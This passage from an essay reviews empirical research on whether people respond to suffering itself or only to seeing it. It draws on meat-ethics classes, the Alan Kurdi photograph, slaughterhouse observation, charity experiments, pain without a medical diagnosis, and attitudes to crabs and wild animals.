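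In the first study, more than half of the students who discussed meat watched at least part of the film, so the footage might have caused the effect. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer tested this with 730 students in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023). Most of the students had teaching assistants who ate meat. All the students read and discussed Rachels, but only about half of the groups saw the film first.

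| | With the film | Without the film |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical | 35% before, 51% after | 37% before, 56% after |
| Pledged to avoid it for 24 hours | 36% | 41% |
| Purchases containing meat | 30% before, 21% after | 30% before, 25% after |

The film made no detectable difference to what students said or pledged. It may have affected what they bought, since the fall was about twice as large with the film (9 points rather than 5), and larger still among purchases over $4.99. But the receipts covered only 113 students, and chance could easily produce the difference between 9 points and 5 in so small a group. The share stayed at about 30% in a comparison group of students who took none of these courses.

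The students who saw no footage changed their opinions as much as those who saw it, and they probably bought less meat too. If people reacted only to the sight of suffering, these students should hardly have changed. This is some of the best evidence that people can respond to suffering they only know about, but it comes from philosophy students in California, and the statistical evidence that those who saw no footage bought less meat is weak.

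Discussion also brings social pressure. In one group 5% of the students pledged, compared with 79% in another. One teaching assistant reported that a student stood up and announced that they would pledge, which seemed to encourage the rest. The pledges were anonymous, but the students could see one another. Some may have bought less meat because they now thought their classmates disapproved of it.

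One student walked out when the film began. Others stayed in the room and closed their eyes.

### The photograph of Alan Kurdi

On 2 September 2015, a photograph of Alan Kurdi, a Syrian child lying drowned on a Turkish beach, spread around the world. More than 20 million people saw it on social media, and newspapers ran it on their front pages the next day. By then the war in Syria had killed an estimated 250,000 people, and the deaths had been public knowledge for years.

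In 2017, Slovic and his colleagues reported on a Swedish Red Cross fund for Syrian refugees that had opened about a month before the photograph appeared.

| | Average donations per day, in Swedish kronor |
|---|---|
| Week before the photograph | 34,284 |
| First week after | 1,908,437 |
| Second week after | 404,626 |
| Six weeks after | 57,990 |

Donations rose 55-fold, then fell by nearly four-fifths within a week. By the sixth week they were no longer clearly above their starting level. The need continued throughout the period, with between 36,000 and 40,000 refugees seeking asylum in Sweden each month.

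Slovic and his colleagues conclude that the photograph created empathy that statistics had not, but that this empathy soon faded. The rise in donations is hard to explain any other way, although the data come from one charity and have no comparison group. Swedes who read the news already knew that Syrians were dying, but in September they saw one of them, Alan Kurdi. It was too late to help him, but seeing him led people to give money for other refugees, most of whom they would never see.

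The fall in donations is weaker evidence of fading concern than it looks. If a thousand people each gave 500 kronor in the first week and went on caring about refugees for the rest of their lives, daily donations would still collapse in the second week, because most people give to an appeal only once. To find out whether concern had faded, researchers would have to ask the same donors for something else later.

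Some donors did commit for longer. Monthly donation sign-ups rose from 106 in August to 1,061 in September, and hardly any of these donors had cancelled by January. (The published figure is 0.02%, which would be a fifth of one donor, so it may be a typo for 2%.) But staying signed up takes no effort, so we can't tell from the cancellation rate whether donors were still thinking about Syria.

Private sponsors in Canada helped refugees settle there, a larger commitment than donating money. *(De)constructing Refugee Vulnerability* cites a survey of sponsors in which 83% said that Alan Kurdi's death had influenced their decision "very" much or "somewhat". *When neoliberals become activists* reports that people who tweeted about his death were more likely to express solidarity with refugees ten weeks later. These findings show that the photograph could be part of a lasting commitment, but not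 how common that was, because the survey covered only people who had become sponsors, and the people who tweeted may have cared about refugees already.

### Where workers see the killing

If seeing suffering were enough to make people oppose it, slaughterhouse workers should be the least willing to accept slaughter. The political scientist Timothy Pachirat took a job in an American slaughterhouse that killed about 2,500 cattle a day, and described it in *Every Twelve Seconds* (2011).

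Most of the workers never saw a live animal, because the layout of the building and the division of the work kept the killing out of their view. The men who drove the cattle towards the man with the stun gun did, and they used electric prods on almost every animal, even when the line was already moving. When Pachirat tried a plastic paddle instead, a coworker snatched it and told him, laughing, that "the point is pain and torture". Another said he used the prod because they would all be fired if the line slowed down. Pachirat thought the second man was closer to the truth, and that at such a pace the workers hardly had time to see each animal for what it was.

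Yet when the police shot a cow that had escaped from a slaughterhouse, the workers were indignant and discussed how unjust it was. Their reaction was like King Xuan's pity for the ox he saw being led to slaughter. They had watched the cow die, and because it had left the line, they saw it as a particular animal.

Pachirat called campaigns that rely on exposure a "politics of sight". He thought they were necessary but doubted that showing people cruelty would reliably make them oppose it. He imagined glass-walled slaughterhouses that charged admission to visitors who enjoyed feeling pity.

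English and Zacka (2021), in *The Politics of Sight*, go further and reject three assumptions behind such campaigns, or at least the way campaigners state them:

1. If we expose a repugnant practice, people will see it.
2. If people see it, they will stop putting up with it.
3. It is better to own up to such practices than to conceal them.

English and Zacka reinterpret Pachirat's observations using *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort of acting against one's view of oneself. A man who needs the job can't easily stop killing cattle, but he can feel less bad about it by coming to think of them as mere meat. On this reading, the prods helped the workers to degrade the animals in their own eyes. Slowing down the line wouldn't prevent that, and being forced to look might make it worse, which is why English and Zacka think some concealment can be desirable.

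A later reply in the same journal agrees that people can see suffering without objecting to it, but gives different reasons. It draws on the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Jacques Derrida to argue that people see through the concepts they grew up with. Someone who has always thought of a cow as just another "animal", below humans and available for their use, may watch its throat being cut without recognising this as violence. On this view, the workers did not need to degrade the cattle, because they already saw them as inferior. The reply also takes the remark about pain and torture literally and suggests, following Nietzsche, that people can enjoy power over those beneath them, as when spectators at a bullfight see all the violence and applaud.

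One man's joke at work is weak evidence that people in general enjoy cruelty. The French viewers readily recognised that something was wrong. The pig film raised their disgust by nearly 4 points on a seven-point scale and lowered their happiness by almost as much. For an ordinary audience, the first of the three assumptions looks fairly safe, but the second is doubtful, since most of those disgusted viewers still kept most of their euro.

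The slaughterhouse workers seem to have overcome their aversion to witnessing suffering by getting used to the sight, without helping the cattle or looking away. Someone who wants there to be less suffering has no reason to count that as a solution, because the cattle suffer as much as before. But the workers depended on the plant for their wages and saw killing all day, so a person who watches one film at home may not harden in the same way.

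### Why fading is hard to interpret

People break resolutions they sincerely want to keep. Someone who joins a gym in January and stops going in March may still want to be fit. Similarly, a student who gives up pork after seeing a film still eats in the same canteen, with the same prices and the same friends ordering sausages. If she starts eating pork again, she may have stopped caring about pigs, or she may have been hungry and in a hurry.

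A change in behaviour can also fade when there was no image to forget. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe an experiment by Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante at Occidental College in California, which covered 215 students and nearly 50,000 meals. Some students had a lesson on how meat affects the climate and on the health benefits of a vegetarian diet. The share of their meals that contained meat fell from about 58% to 54%, then slowly returned to roughly its earlier level by the end of the year. The lesson was not about suffering, so the students can't have gone back to meat because they had forgotten what suffering looked like. (Lessons about animal farming have sometimes changed students' diets for years, so a return is not inevitable.)

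How quickly each effect wore off may be more informative. The effect of the climate lesson took months to wear off, much longer than that of the German pig film. We would expect this if feelings about a sight fade faster than beliefs do. But the two groups of students also differed in country, canteen and much else, so this is only weak evidence.

A lasting change in behavior doesn't prove concern either. A person who has felt sick at the smell of bacon since she saw a slaughterhouse may never eat it again, but still think about pigs no more than she did before.

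To separate these possibilities, we need to know how fast a clearly sincere motive fades. Suppose that half of the meals people buy in a canteen contain meat. One group watches a film about pig farms, and another an equally vivid film about what meat may do to their own hearts. Straight afterwards, both groups cut meat to 40% of their meals. Six weeks later, the heart group has returned to 45% and the pig group to 49%. People presumably care about their own hearts, so habit, price and forgetting can explain a rise of five points. The pig group's other four points need another explanation.

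The researchers could then remind the pig group. Half would read a plain sentence stating that the sows are still in their crates, and half would see a picture from the film. If the sentence brings meat back down to 41%, these people still cared about the sows but had stopped thinking about them. If only the picture works, they were responding to the sight. If neither works, they may have decided that their lunches make no difference to pigs. The emails in the documentary trial reminded people only of what they had pledged, not of how animals were living.

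This comparison would only separate the effect of seeing from the effect of knowing, because a sentence can bring back guilt as well as concern. It also wouldn't show whether people had given up on their resolution or were failing to keep it. To find out, the canteen could ask everyone in the sixth week to choose all of next term's lunches in advance, on an anonymous form they can't change later. A student who has gone back to pork but orders three months of vegetarian lunches still wants to eat less meat, and just finds it hard to refuse a sausage in front of her.

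## Changing how much suffering is relieved, and who relieves it

Films and photographs change what people see without changing the amount of suffering. Researchers can instead leave the sufferers out of sight and change how many of them a gift would help, or tell the donor that someone else has already helped.

A person who wants there to be less suffering should offer more money to relieve more of it. She needn't offer twice as much to help twice as many sufferers, because she has other uses for her money, but her offer should rise noticeably. She should also be glad if a stranger relieves the suffering first, since the sufferers are just as well off and she keeps her money. A donor who gives for the warm glow of helping may be disappointed instead.

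### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

The best-known test of whether people value relieving more suffering over less is about birds. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil in 1989, Exxon expected a claim for damages that included non-use value, the value people place on things they don't use themselves. It hired a group at the Research Triangle Institute to examine the surveys economists use to measure this value.

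In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) asked people at shopping malls what they would pay to stop migratory waterfowl from dying in oil-holding ponds. Each group read a different estimate of how many birds would die, either 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000. The researchers chose these numbers to cover the range of losses from real spills.

The averages usually quoted from the study are 80, 78 and 88 dollars. The largest number of birds was a hundred times the smallest, but the average offer was only a tenth higher, so the offer per bird fell from 4 cents to less than a twentieth of a cent. This is called scope insensitivity. Limited budgets might explain why people didn't offer 8,000 dollars for the largest number, but not why they offered as much as 80 for the smallest. Perhaps each respondent pictured one bird soaked in oil and chose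 an amount based on how that made them feel.

The result suited Exxon, because a survey that can't distinguish a small loss from a huge one is a poor basis for damages. Kevin Boyle, one of the researchers, wrote in 2010 that the group chose its questions "without any pressure or guidance from Exxon". But they knew the findings might end up in court, so they kept the questions simple enough for a judge or jury.

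In *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, the economist Richard Carson argues that such surveys are not typically insensitive to amount, and notes how much of the criticism came from Exxon-sponsored research. *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation* (Lopes and Kipperberg, 2020) examined what people would pay to prevent oil spills of four sizes in Arctic Norway, and its main analysis was ambiguous about whether the amount depended on the size of the spill. The wider debate has become rather personal. Whitehead (2024) replied to Desvousges and two colleagues, who had accused him of a dozen mistakes. He conceded one, said it left his conclusions unchanged, and defended most of the others as standard practice.

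The bird study is also an imperfect test of concern about suffering, because people can value birds for other reasons. *scope insensitivity*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, points out that a few dozen rescued birds may breed until they fill the available habitat, so someone who wants a thriving population needn't value birds in proportion to their number. The post adds that the research doesn't show how much people who say they want the greatest total good respond to numbers. They would make a useful comparison group, because if even they offered 80 dollars for 2,000 birds and 88 for 200,000, the question would probably be flawed.

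### One girl or three million children

In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) paid people on a Pennsylvania campus five dollars to fill in a survey about technology, then gave them a letter inviting them to donate some of the money to Save the Children. Some letters had a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger. Others gave statistics, for example that food shortages in Malawi were affecting more than three million children.

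In the first experiment, with 121 people, readers gave an average of $2.83 for Rokia, more than twice the $1.17 given after the statistics. Psychologists call this the *identifiable-victim effect*, a tendency to give more to a particular person than to people described only by numbers. The experiment doesn't quite test whether people respond to the amount of suffering relieved, because five dollars buys about the same food whichever letter prompts the gift. Someone who wanted to reduce suffering should therefore have given about the same after either letter.

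The researchers tried to remove the inconsistency by telling some people about the effect before they donated. Those people gave $1.36 when they read about Rokia and $1.26 when they read only statistics, so the amounts became similar because people gave less to Rokia. In another experiment, with 159 people, readers gave $2.38 for Rokia alone, $1.14 after reading only the statistics, and $1.43 for Rokia when her letter included the statistics. Learning about millions of other hungry children made people give less to Rokia, although her need was the same.

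One possible reason is that people respond to proportions. Small and colleagues note that ten deaths in a community of 200 cause more concern than ten deaths in a population of millions. Rokia is one victim out of one when she is presented alone, but one out of millions when she is presented with the statistics. Markowitz, Slovic and colleagues argue in *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* (2013) that knowing about people we can't help shouldn't discourage us from helping those we can.

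The effect has not replicated well. Maier and colleagues (2024) repeated the Rokia experiments on a larger scale with hypothetical donations and found no sign of it. According to FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a public atlas of replication attempts, the choice of victim explained 0.0% of the variation in donations (95% confidence interval up to 0.3%). In the original experiment it explained about 6%. It isn't obvious why real donations would make people favour Rokia, even if people are more careful with real money.

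Even before the replication failed, the evidence pointed to a small effect. A meta-analysis of 41 studies found a correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping, equivalent to a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation. Donations in the first Rokia experiment had a standard deviation of around two dollars, so an effect of that size would have raised them by about 20 cents, not $1.66. The effect seemed reliable mainly when there was a single victim, or when the appeal had features such as a photograph of a child in poverty. Rokia's letter had those features, so their absence can't explain why the replication failed. *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (Majumder, Tai and colleagues, 2024) repeated another well-known experiment with 2,003 people and again found no greater generosity towards a single identified victim.

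A name and a face in a charity letter appear to raise donations only slightly on average, if at all. A news event may work differently, since the people who gave after seeing the photograph of Alan Kurdi were not taking part in a survey.

A null result doesn't support the view that people want less suffering, either. Donors who think carefully about what five dollars will do should give the same amount after both letters, and so should donors who ignore numbers.

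### Do people hold their compassion down?

Some experiments have found that people feel less for several victims than for one. *Helping one or helping many?* pooled 95 samples totaling 13,259 people and found that larger groups of victims tended to get less help. Slovic's explanation is that our emotions respond to individuals but hardly to groups.

Cameron and Payne (2011), in *Escaping Affect*, suggested instead that people expect compassion for a large group to be expensive or overwhelming, so they keep themselves from feeling it. If so, people who seem indifferent to mass suffering can care about it but avoid doing so, much like the students who would rather not see the pig farm.

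In their first experiment, 120 students read about either one or eight children in Darfur, a region of Sudan at war. Half of the students expected only to rate their feelings, while the other half also expected to be asked how much they would donate. Students who did not expect a request felt more compassion for eight children than for one. Those who did expect one felt less compassion for eight than for one, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. So the experiment suggests that expecting a request reduces compassion for eight children, but it doesn't establish that people felt less for eight than for one.

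In a second experiment, 60 students moved a slider to show how upset they were as they looked at the children. Those who were good at controlling their emotions were less upset by larger groups, while those who were bad at it showed no clear difference. In a third experiment, the researchers told some students to stay detached and others to let themselves feel whatever came. Only the detached students were clearly less upset about eight children than about one. Their feelings about the eight children never rose, rather than rising and then falling.

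Hagman, Tinghög and colleagues (2022), in *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited*, repeated the first experiment with 1,177 people. This time participants felt more compassion for eight children than for one, whether or not they expected a request. The interaction that had supported Cameron and Payne's explanation was missing. (Slovic, who favours the rival explanation, was one of the researchers.)

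The replication also exposed a weakness in the method. About 59% of the participants who had heard nothing about donating expected a request anyway, probably because the page looked like a charity advertisement. A third of those who *had* been told to expect one said they didn't. Hagman and colleagues therefore also compared people by what they said they had expected. Those who expected a request felt slightly more compassion, which is some evidence against Cameron and Payne's explanation. Scores on a short questionnaire about difficulty in controlling emotions also made no significant difference to how people responded to one child or eight, contrary to Cameron and Payne's second experiment. The replication did not repeat their third experiment, which had only 112 students.

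People felt more compassion for eight children than for one, which is mildly encouraging. But the number of children explained only about 2% of the variation in compassion, and people did not clearly offer more money for the larger group.

### Comparing the options side by side

In most of these studies, each person saw only one number. Defenders of human concern can therefore reply that people value numbers sensibly when they can compare them. Psychologists call judging one option alone *separate evaluation* and judging several together *joint evaluation*.

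Suppose a charity treats injured dogs. Ann reads that it will treat 10 dogs and offers 20 dollars. Ben reads that it will treat 100 and also offers 20. Neither knows whether that is a lot for a charity. Carol reads about both programmes and offers 20 dollars for the 10 dogs and 80 for the 100. Comparing Ann with Ben suggests that the number of dogs makes no difference, while Carol's offers suggest that it matters a lot. Yet all three might have the same values, since Ann might have answered as Carol did if she had read both descriptions.

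An experiment by Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov, which Small and colleagues describe, supports this only in part. Some people were shown either a single identified victim or a group of identified victims, and those shown the single victim gave more. Others were shown both and could give to either, both or neither. They gave similar amounts to each, so comparing the options removed the preference for the single victim but didn't lead people to give more to the group. People shown both options were also less likely to give than those shown only one, and their average gift was smaller.

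On Watson's account of valuing, Carol's answers are better evidence than Ann's, because Carol has thought about the difference. But she may have inferred that the number ought to matter from seeing 10 and 100 next to each other in the question. Real appeals also usually arrive one at a time, so even if Carol sincerely wants to help more dogs, she will seldom have a second programme to compare when she decides what to give.

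### When someone else gives first

The other test keeps the need the same and changes how much of it other people meet. Economists say other people's giving *crowds out* a donor's own when she gives less in response.

Suppose a donor cares only about the total that a cause receives. She has *w* dollars, and others give *O* dollars to the cause. As a simple case, suppose she would like the cause to get a fixed share *s* of the two sums combined. Others have already given *O*, so her own gift is

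*g* = *s*(*w* + *O*) − *O*

as long as that is more than zero. Each extra dollar from others reduces her gift by 1 − *s* dollars. If she has 1,000 dollars, others give nothing and *s* is 0.02, she gives 20 dollars. If a stranger then gives 10 dollars, her gift falls to $10.20. She has cut it by 98 cents for each dollar the stranger gave. She doesn't cut it by the full dollar because the stranger has in effect made her richer, and she spends 2% of the gain on the cause.

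A donor moved only by warm glow has no reason to consider *O*. If she likes to give away 2% of her money, she gives 20 dollars whatever the stranger does.

Many researchers have run the test with the kind of tax described earlier. When the tax is a dollar, a donor who cares only about the total cuts her gift by the full dollar. But the tax also makes a warm-glow donor poorer, so she gives less too. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues point out that someone moved purely by warm glow who gives away four-fifths of her money would cut her gift by 80 cents. An experimenter who saw only this cut might conclude that she cared mostly about the cause.

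Results of earlier experiments range from no crowding out to complete crowding out. In a 1993 experiment, Andreoni found that gifts fell by about 72 cents for each dollar of tax. In 2005, Catherine Eckel and her colleagues found that gifts fell by either nothing or the full dollar, depending on how they described the tax.

### Books for a child after a fire

Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues suspected that part of this disagreement came from measuring at different levels of giving by others. They paired each of 85 students at the University of Pittsburgh with a different child, aged 1 to 12, whose home had suffered a serious fire. A foundation would pay a fixed sum towards books for the child, and the student could add to it from money the researchers provided. The American Red Cross would give the child the books immediately after the fire. Nobody else was buying books for these children, so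 each student knew how much the child would get.

Each student made six decisions with different sums of money, and the researchers carried out one, chosen at random. The choices were anonymous, which removed most of the reward for looking generous. The students gave $20.82 on average, about half of what they had.

In some comparisons, the researchers moved six dollars from the student to the foundation's gift, as a tax would:

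| | Foundation gives | Student has | Cut in gift per dollar moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low outside giving | $4, then $10 | $46, then $40 | 97 cents |
| High outside giving | $28, then $34 | $46, then $40 | 82 cents |

At the low level, the students behaved almost exactly like people who cared only about the child's books. At the high level, they cut their gifts by significantly less than a dollar. The estimated fall in crowding out from the low level to the high one is suggestive but not conclusive (*p* = 0.07).

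The comparisons without a tax are more informative. When students had a fixed 40 dollars and the foundation increased its gift, they cut their own gifts by 64 cents per extra dollar when the foundation gave little and by 42 cents when it gave a lot. This difference is less likely to be chance (*p* = 0.013). Students gave the child about a third of each extra dollar of their own, so someone who cared only about the child's total should have cut her gift by about two-thirds of each extra dollar from the foundation at both levels, and someone moved only by warm glow shouldn't have cut it at all. The students therefore look almost purely altruistic when the foundation gave little and more mixed when it gave a lot, as the formula for mixed motives described earlier predicts.

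When the researchers fitted a single set of preferences to all the students, warm glow made up about 3% of the weight on giving. The average across individual students was 21%, because a few cared about little besides warm glow.

This is good evidence that people can care about the result, not just their part in it. It fits Batson's finding that people who felt empathy were happier when a victim was safe, even if they hadn't been the ones to help. But the students were giving away money they had only just received. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues also warn that warm glow may matter more for other causes, such as a donor's old university.

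### Counting what is left to relieve

People hardly distinguish 2,000 birds from 200,000, yet the students responded precisely to a few dollars' worth of books, perhaps because their questions were easier. They knew what the child would receive, could picture ten dollars' worth of books, and made all six decisions in one sitting, which made them more like Carol than Ann. The good result on who relieves suffering and the bad result on amount may therefore reflect how hard it is to judge a large number on its own, as well as what people want.

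Neither test separates suffering people see from suffering they don't. None of the students saw the child, so they weren't paying to be spared the sight. But they had read a Red Cross coordinator's description of children sitting on the kerb after a fire with no one to talk to. A student who only wanted to stop picturing that child would have been as content with the foundation's books as with her own, so she would have cut her gift just as an altruist would.

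Changing the amount of suffering relieved has a similar problem. People who care only about what they can see would probably offer little more to help 200,000 unseen birds than 2,000, but so would people who care about every bird and can't grasp the numbers. And if the birds were lying on a beach in front of them, people who only wanted to stop seeing them might well pay more to clear away more of them.

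Researchers could learn more by changing together how much suffering is relieved, who relieves it and whether the donor can see it. Suppose the woman with the neighbour's dog would offer 30 dollars to help 10 injured dogs across town, and 50 dollars to help 20. We then tell her that there are 20 dogs, but that a stranger has already paid to treat 10 of them. If she cares about the dogs' suffering, she should offer about 30 dollars, because 10 are still in pain. If she offers 50, she is responding to the size of the appeal, or wants to do as much as she would have done without the stranger.

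We would then ask another group the same questions about dogs they can see and hear from the kitchen window. If both groups return to their lower offer, they are counting the suffering that remains whether or not they see it. If the window group does so but the other group offers the same few dollars for any number of dogs across town, people's interest in the result depends on having to watch it. Both groups should read a reminder about the dogs just before answering, so that any difference isn't just because the dogs across town are easier to forget.

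## Suffering with no outward sign, or with no one to blame

Some suffering has no outward sign and no one to blame for it. A dog in pain usually whimpers, and a shopper who dislikes battery cages can blame the farmer for them. But a woman with a bad back may sit through dinner without wincing, a crab has no expression we can read, and nobody is to blame when a fox in a remote wood dies slowly of disease.

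These cases help distinguish people who want there to be less suffering from people who respond mainly to groans or to cruelty. The suffering may be as bad as any that people notice, so the first group should care about it just as much, provided they believe it exists, while the second should care less. The main difficulty is telling whether people believe it exists. A groan is evidence of pain as well as something unpleasant to hear, so someone who does nothing when there is no groan may doubt that there is much pain to relieve, rather than be indifferent to it.

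### Pain that doctors can't explain

Lies De Ruddere and other psychologists at Ghent University in Belgium have studied how people react to real pain that has no medical explanation. In the first two experiments of *We discount the pain of others when pain has no medical explanation*, De Ruddere, Goubert and colleagues showed volunteers eight-second videos of four patients moving a painful shoulder. All four patients grimaced to a similar, moderate degree. Beforehand, the volunteers read short descriptions saying that a doctor had found an injury or inflammation in two of the patients and no injury in the other two. The researchers rotated the descriptions among the patients, so different volunteers saw the same grimace paired with different findings.

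The table gives the average ratings out of 100. The first experiment had 39 volunteers and the second had 41.

| | First: injury found | First: no injury found | Second: injury found | Second: no injury found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's pain | 48 | 39 | 54 | 40 |
| Sympathy | 50 | 40 | 52 | 44 |
| Volunteer's own distress | 18 | 14 | 19 | 15 |
| Willingness to help with daily activities | 44 | 34 | 48 | 35 |

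The volunteers were less willing to help when there was no injury, but they also thought the patient was in less pain. Their estimates of the pain fell by 20% in the first experiment and 26% in the second, and their willingness to help fell by 24% and 26%. Willingness to help therefore fell about in proportion to the pain they believed in, if we can treat these ratings as amounts, which is a stretch. It looks more like they doubted the pain than that they were indifferent to it. They also reported little distress of their own in any condition, so they probably weren't helping mainly to relieve it, though an eight-second video may be too short to cause much distress.

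A year later, the same group, De Ruddere, Goubert and colleagues, looked for the cause of the discounting. In the experiment reported in *Discounting pain in the absence of medical evidence*, 62 volunteers watched patients with chronic back pain do tasks such as lifting a box or picking up marbles. The volunteers also rated how likely each patient was to be faking, and how positively or negatively they felt about the patient. When doctors had found no cause for the pain, suspicion of faking rose from 2.75 to 4.32 out of 10, and the average feeling about the patient fell from 3.37 to 0.97 on a scale from −10 to 10. Statistically, the lower opinion of the patient accounted for all of the fall in sympathy and willingness to help, and suspicion accounted for part of it.

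This reflects worse on the volunteers than simple doubt would, because someone who wants there to be less pain shouldn't need to like the person who has it. But the volunteers rated the patients' pain before saying how they felt about the patients, so they may have thought less of a patient because they had already decided he was exaggerating.

Two of the patients showed a lot of pain and two showed little, and this made more difference than the diagnosis did. On a common scale, the effect of strong expression on willingness to help was 0.63, against 0.31 for a medical explanation. That is what we should expect from anyone who treats a grimace as evidence. However, the researchers then told the volunteers how much pain each patient had reported and asked for a new estimate. The new estimates were further from the patient's own figure when the patient had shown little pain. Diderot's man who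 bleeds without complaint could apparently tell people that he was in agony and still have trouble convincing them. (With only two patients of each kind, something else about them might explain the difference.)

In a later experiment by De Ruddere, Bosmans and colleagues, reported in *Patients are socially excluded when their pain has no medical explanation*, volunteers were told that the four patients they had just watched were in the building, and were asked to pick two as partners for a game. Of 58 volunteers, 19 chose the two patients whose pain had a medical explanation, and only 6 chose the two whose pain had none. If they had chosen at random, about ten would have picked each pair. Having a medical explanation for pain doesn't make anyone better at games, so the volunteers seem to have been avoiding the patients without one, and doubt about the pain doesn't obviously explain why.

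People with fibromyalgia, which causes widespread pain that doctors don't fully understand, describe similar treatment. *The Experience of Stigma in People Affected by Fibromyalgia*, which combines many interview studies, reports that friends, relatives and clinicians disbelieved patients because their symptoms were invisible. One patient said other people's scorn "hurts more than the pain we feel".

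People can care a good deal about a stranger's pain when they have no reason to doubt it. In an experiment with 80 pairs of adults, people gave up about twice as much money to spare a stranger pain as to spare themselves, even though their decisions were secret, according to PsyPost's *Most people would rather harm themselves than others for profit* (2014). But they were choosing whether to profit from hurting someone, so they may have been paying to avoid guilt. The neighbours of a man with an undiagnosed bad back would have no such guilt to avoid, because they didn't cause his pain.

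### Depression and blindness

Mental illness can be very unpleasant with few outward signs. In *What's It Worth?*, Smith, Damschroder and colleagues (2012) asked 710 American adults to imagine that they would develop an illness within a month unless they took a pill, and to state the most they would pay for the pill each month. Respondents also rated how much each illness would reduce their quality of life.

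| | Burden, out of 100 | Median monthly payment to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 37 | $92 |
| Amputation below the knee | 41 | $99 |
| Partial blindness | 53 | $109 |
| Moderate depression | 51 | $77 |
| Schizophrenia | 63 | $101 |

Respondents thought depression about as bad as partial blindness but would pay much less to avoid it. Averaged over the illnesses, they offered $2.76 to avoid each point of burden from a physical illness and $1.70 for a mental one, about 40% less. Leaving out the 260 people who had experienced any of the illnesses made no real difference.

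This result doesn't show that people neglect suffering they can't see, because these people were paying to avoid their *own* depression, which would not be hidden from them. If someone undervalues relief from her own misery, she may undervalue relief from a stranger's for the same reason. Smith and colleagues suggest that some respondents may have expected to get over a mental illness by willpower, or doubted that the pill would work.

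The discount is also not very consistent. *Willingness to pay for a quality-adjusted life year for depressive disorders* compared what people would pay for relief from depression and from heart disease. Median offers ranged from 1,000 to 1,500 euros for depression and from 1,000 to 2,000 for heart disease, and differed clearly in only two scenarios. In one of those, the heart patients would get a bypass and the depressed patients would get electroconvulsive therapy, which many people would pay to avoid.

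Questions about public spending involve other people's suffering. Smith and colleagues cite a 1996 American survey in which 68% wanted the government to spend more on health care, but only 50% wanted it to spend more on mental health care. In Germany, researchers gave people a list of nine illnesses and asked them to choose three whose funding should be safe from cuts. *The German population’s attitude towards mental disorders* reports that more than 75% chose cancer in 2001, while depression, schizophrenia and alcohol dependence ranked in the bottom three. About 18% chose depression in 2011, when it ranked sixth, and one in four chose it in 2020, when it ranked fourth.

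Depression did not become easier to see between 2001 and 2020, so its invisibility can't fully explain why so few people chose it at first. Schizophrenia often shows in a person's speech and behaviour, yet fewer than 10% chose it in 2011. Fear of patients, blame and ignorance could explain these rankings at least as well as a lack of outward signs. People may also have wanted to protect treatment for illnesses that kill, whether or not those illnesses cause the most suffering.

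### Fish, crabs and the hissing pot

Unlike people, fish can't describe pain that doesn't show, and their faces don't change in any way that we recognise as pain. In *Why we ignore the suffering of wild animals*, the advocacy group Animal Ethics (2025) argues that we care more about animals that are large, seem intelligent and are easy to relate to. It cites Miralles, Raymond and Lecointre (2019), who found that people feel less empathy and compassion for a species the longer ago its ancestors diverged from ours. Participants chose between photographs of animals, so the study tested the effect of likeness to humans rather than of cries or signs of distress.

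Donors show a similar preference. Simonyan (2017), in *Why cuteness wins over neediness when making charitable donations*, writes that most people she asks say need is the key consideration in choosing a charity, but that the neediest often get a disproportionately small share of donations. One of her examples is animal conservation, but its donors may want to preserve a species they like without thinking about its suffering.

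People may care more about an animal that resembles humans because it is easier to pity, but also because the resemblance is evidence that it feels pain. A creature with a brain like ours is more likely to have experiences like ours. Someone who helps a dog before a crab may simply be more confident that the dog can suffer.

We can separate doubt from indifference with some arithmetic. Suppose a woman would pay 10 dollars to spare a dog an hour of severe pain, and she is certain that dogs feel pain. Let *p* be the probability she gives to a crab's feeling pain as bad as the dog's, and *c* how much she cares about a crab's pain compared with an equal pain in a dog. For the crab she should then offer

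*p* × *c* × 10 dollars

If she offers 50 cents and thinks there is only a 5% chance that crabs feel such pain, *c* is 1. She cares about a crab's pain as much as a dog's, and doubt accounts for the whole difference. If she offers the same 50 cents but puts the chance at 80%, *c* is one-sixteenth, and most of the difference comes from caring less about a crab's pain. A survey that asks only what people would pay for crabs can't distinguish the two cases. It also has to ask about *p*, or ask what people would pay if scientists proved that crabs feel pain.

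However, people's stated beliefs can be convenient for them. In experiments by Leach and colleagues, committed meat eaters were less interested than others in facts about intelligent pigs, and a person who wants to eat crab has a motive to doubt that crabs feel pain. Sleegers and Moss, in *Measuring Wild Animal Welfare Attitudes*, cite earlier research in which people who more strongly favoured their own species also thought animals less able to suffer. Either attitude could cause the other. If people give up a doubt when they see evidence, the doubt was probably sincere. Britain recognised crabs, lobsters and octopuses as sentient in law in 2022, after a review for the government found strong evidence that they are, but legislators made that decision, not the public.

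Boiling lobsters is a rough test of how much sound matters by itself. Lobsters have no vocal cords, and the hiss that sometimes comes from the pot is escaping air or steam. A cook who knows this learns nothing about the lobsters' pain from the hiss. If she still finds a hissing pot harder to bear than a silent one, she is reacting to the noise, and if she has no objection to boiling lobsters in silence, her discomfort at the hiss is not concern for the lobsters.

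### What people say about wild animals

Most wild animals are small, and humans almost never see them suffer. Animal Ethics estimates that there are between one and ten quintillion wild animals (a quintillion is a million million million), most of them insects. It calculates that if a year represented all the animals alive at one time, the ones that humans exploit would take up 14 seconds.

In an online study summarised in Faunalytics' *Wild Animal Suffering*, 1,371 Americans were asked whether humanity should take steps to reduce wild animals' suffering, even if this meant significant changes to nature. They were also asked about redesigning ecosystems to reduce disease and predation, even if this eliminated some species, and about removing predators and managing their prey to prevent overpopulation. Each participant then read one of three paragraphs in favour of action, which used the language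 of intervention, active participation or stewardship, and answered the questions again.

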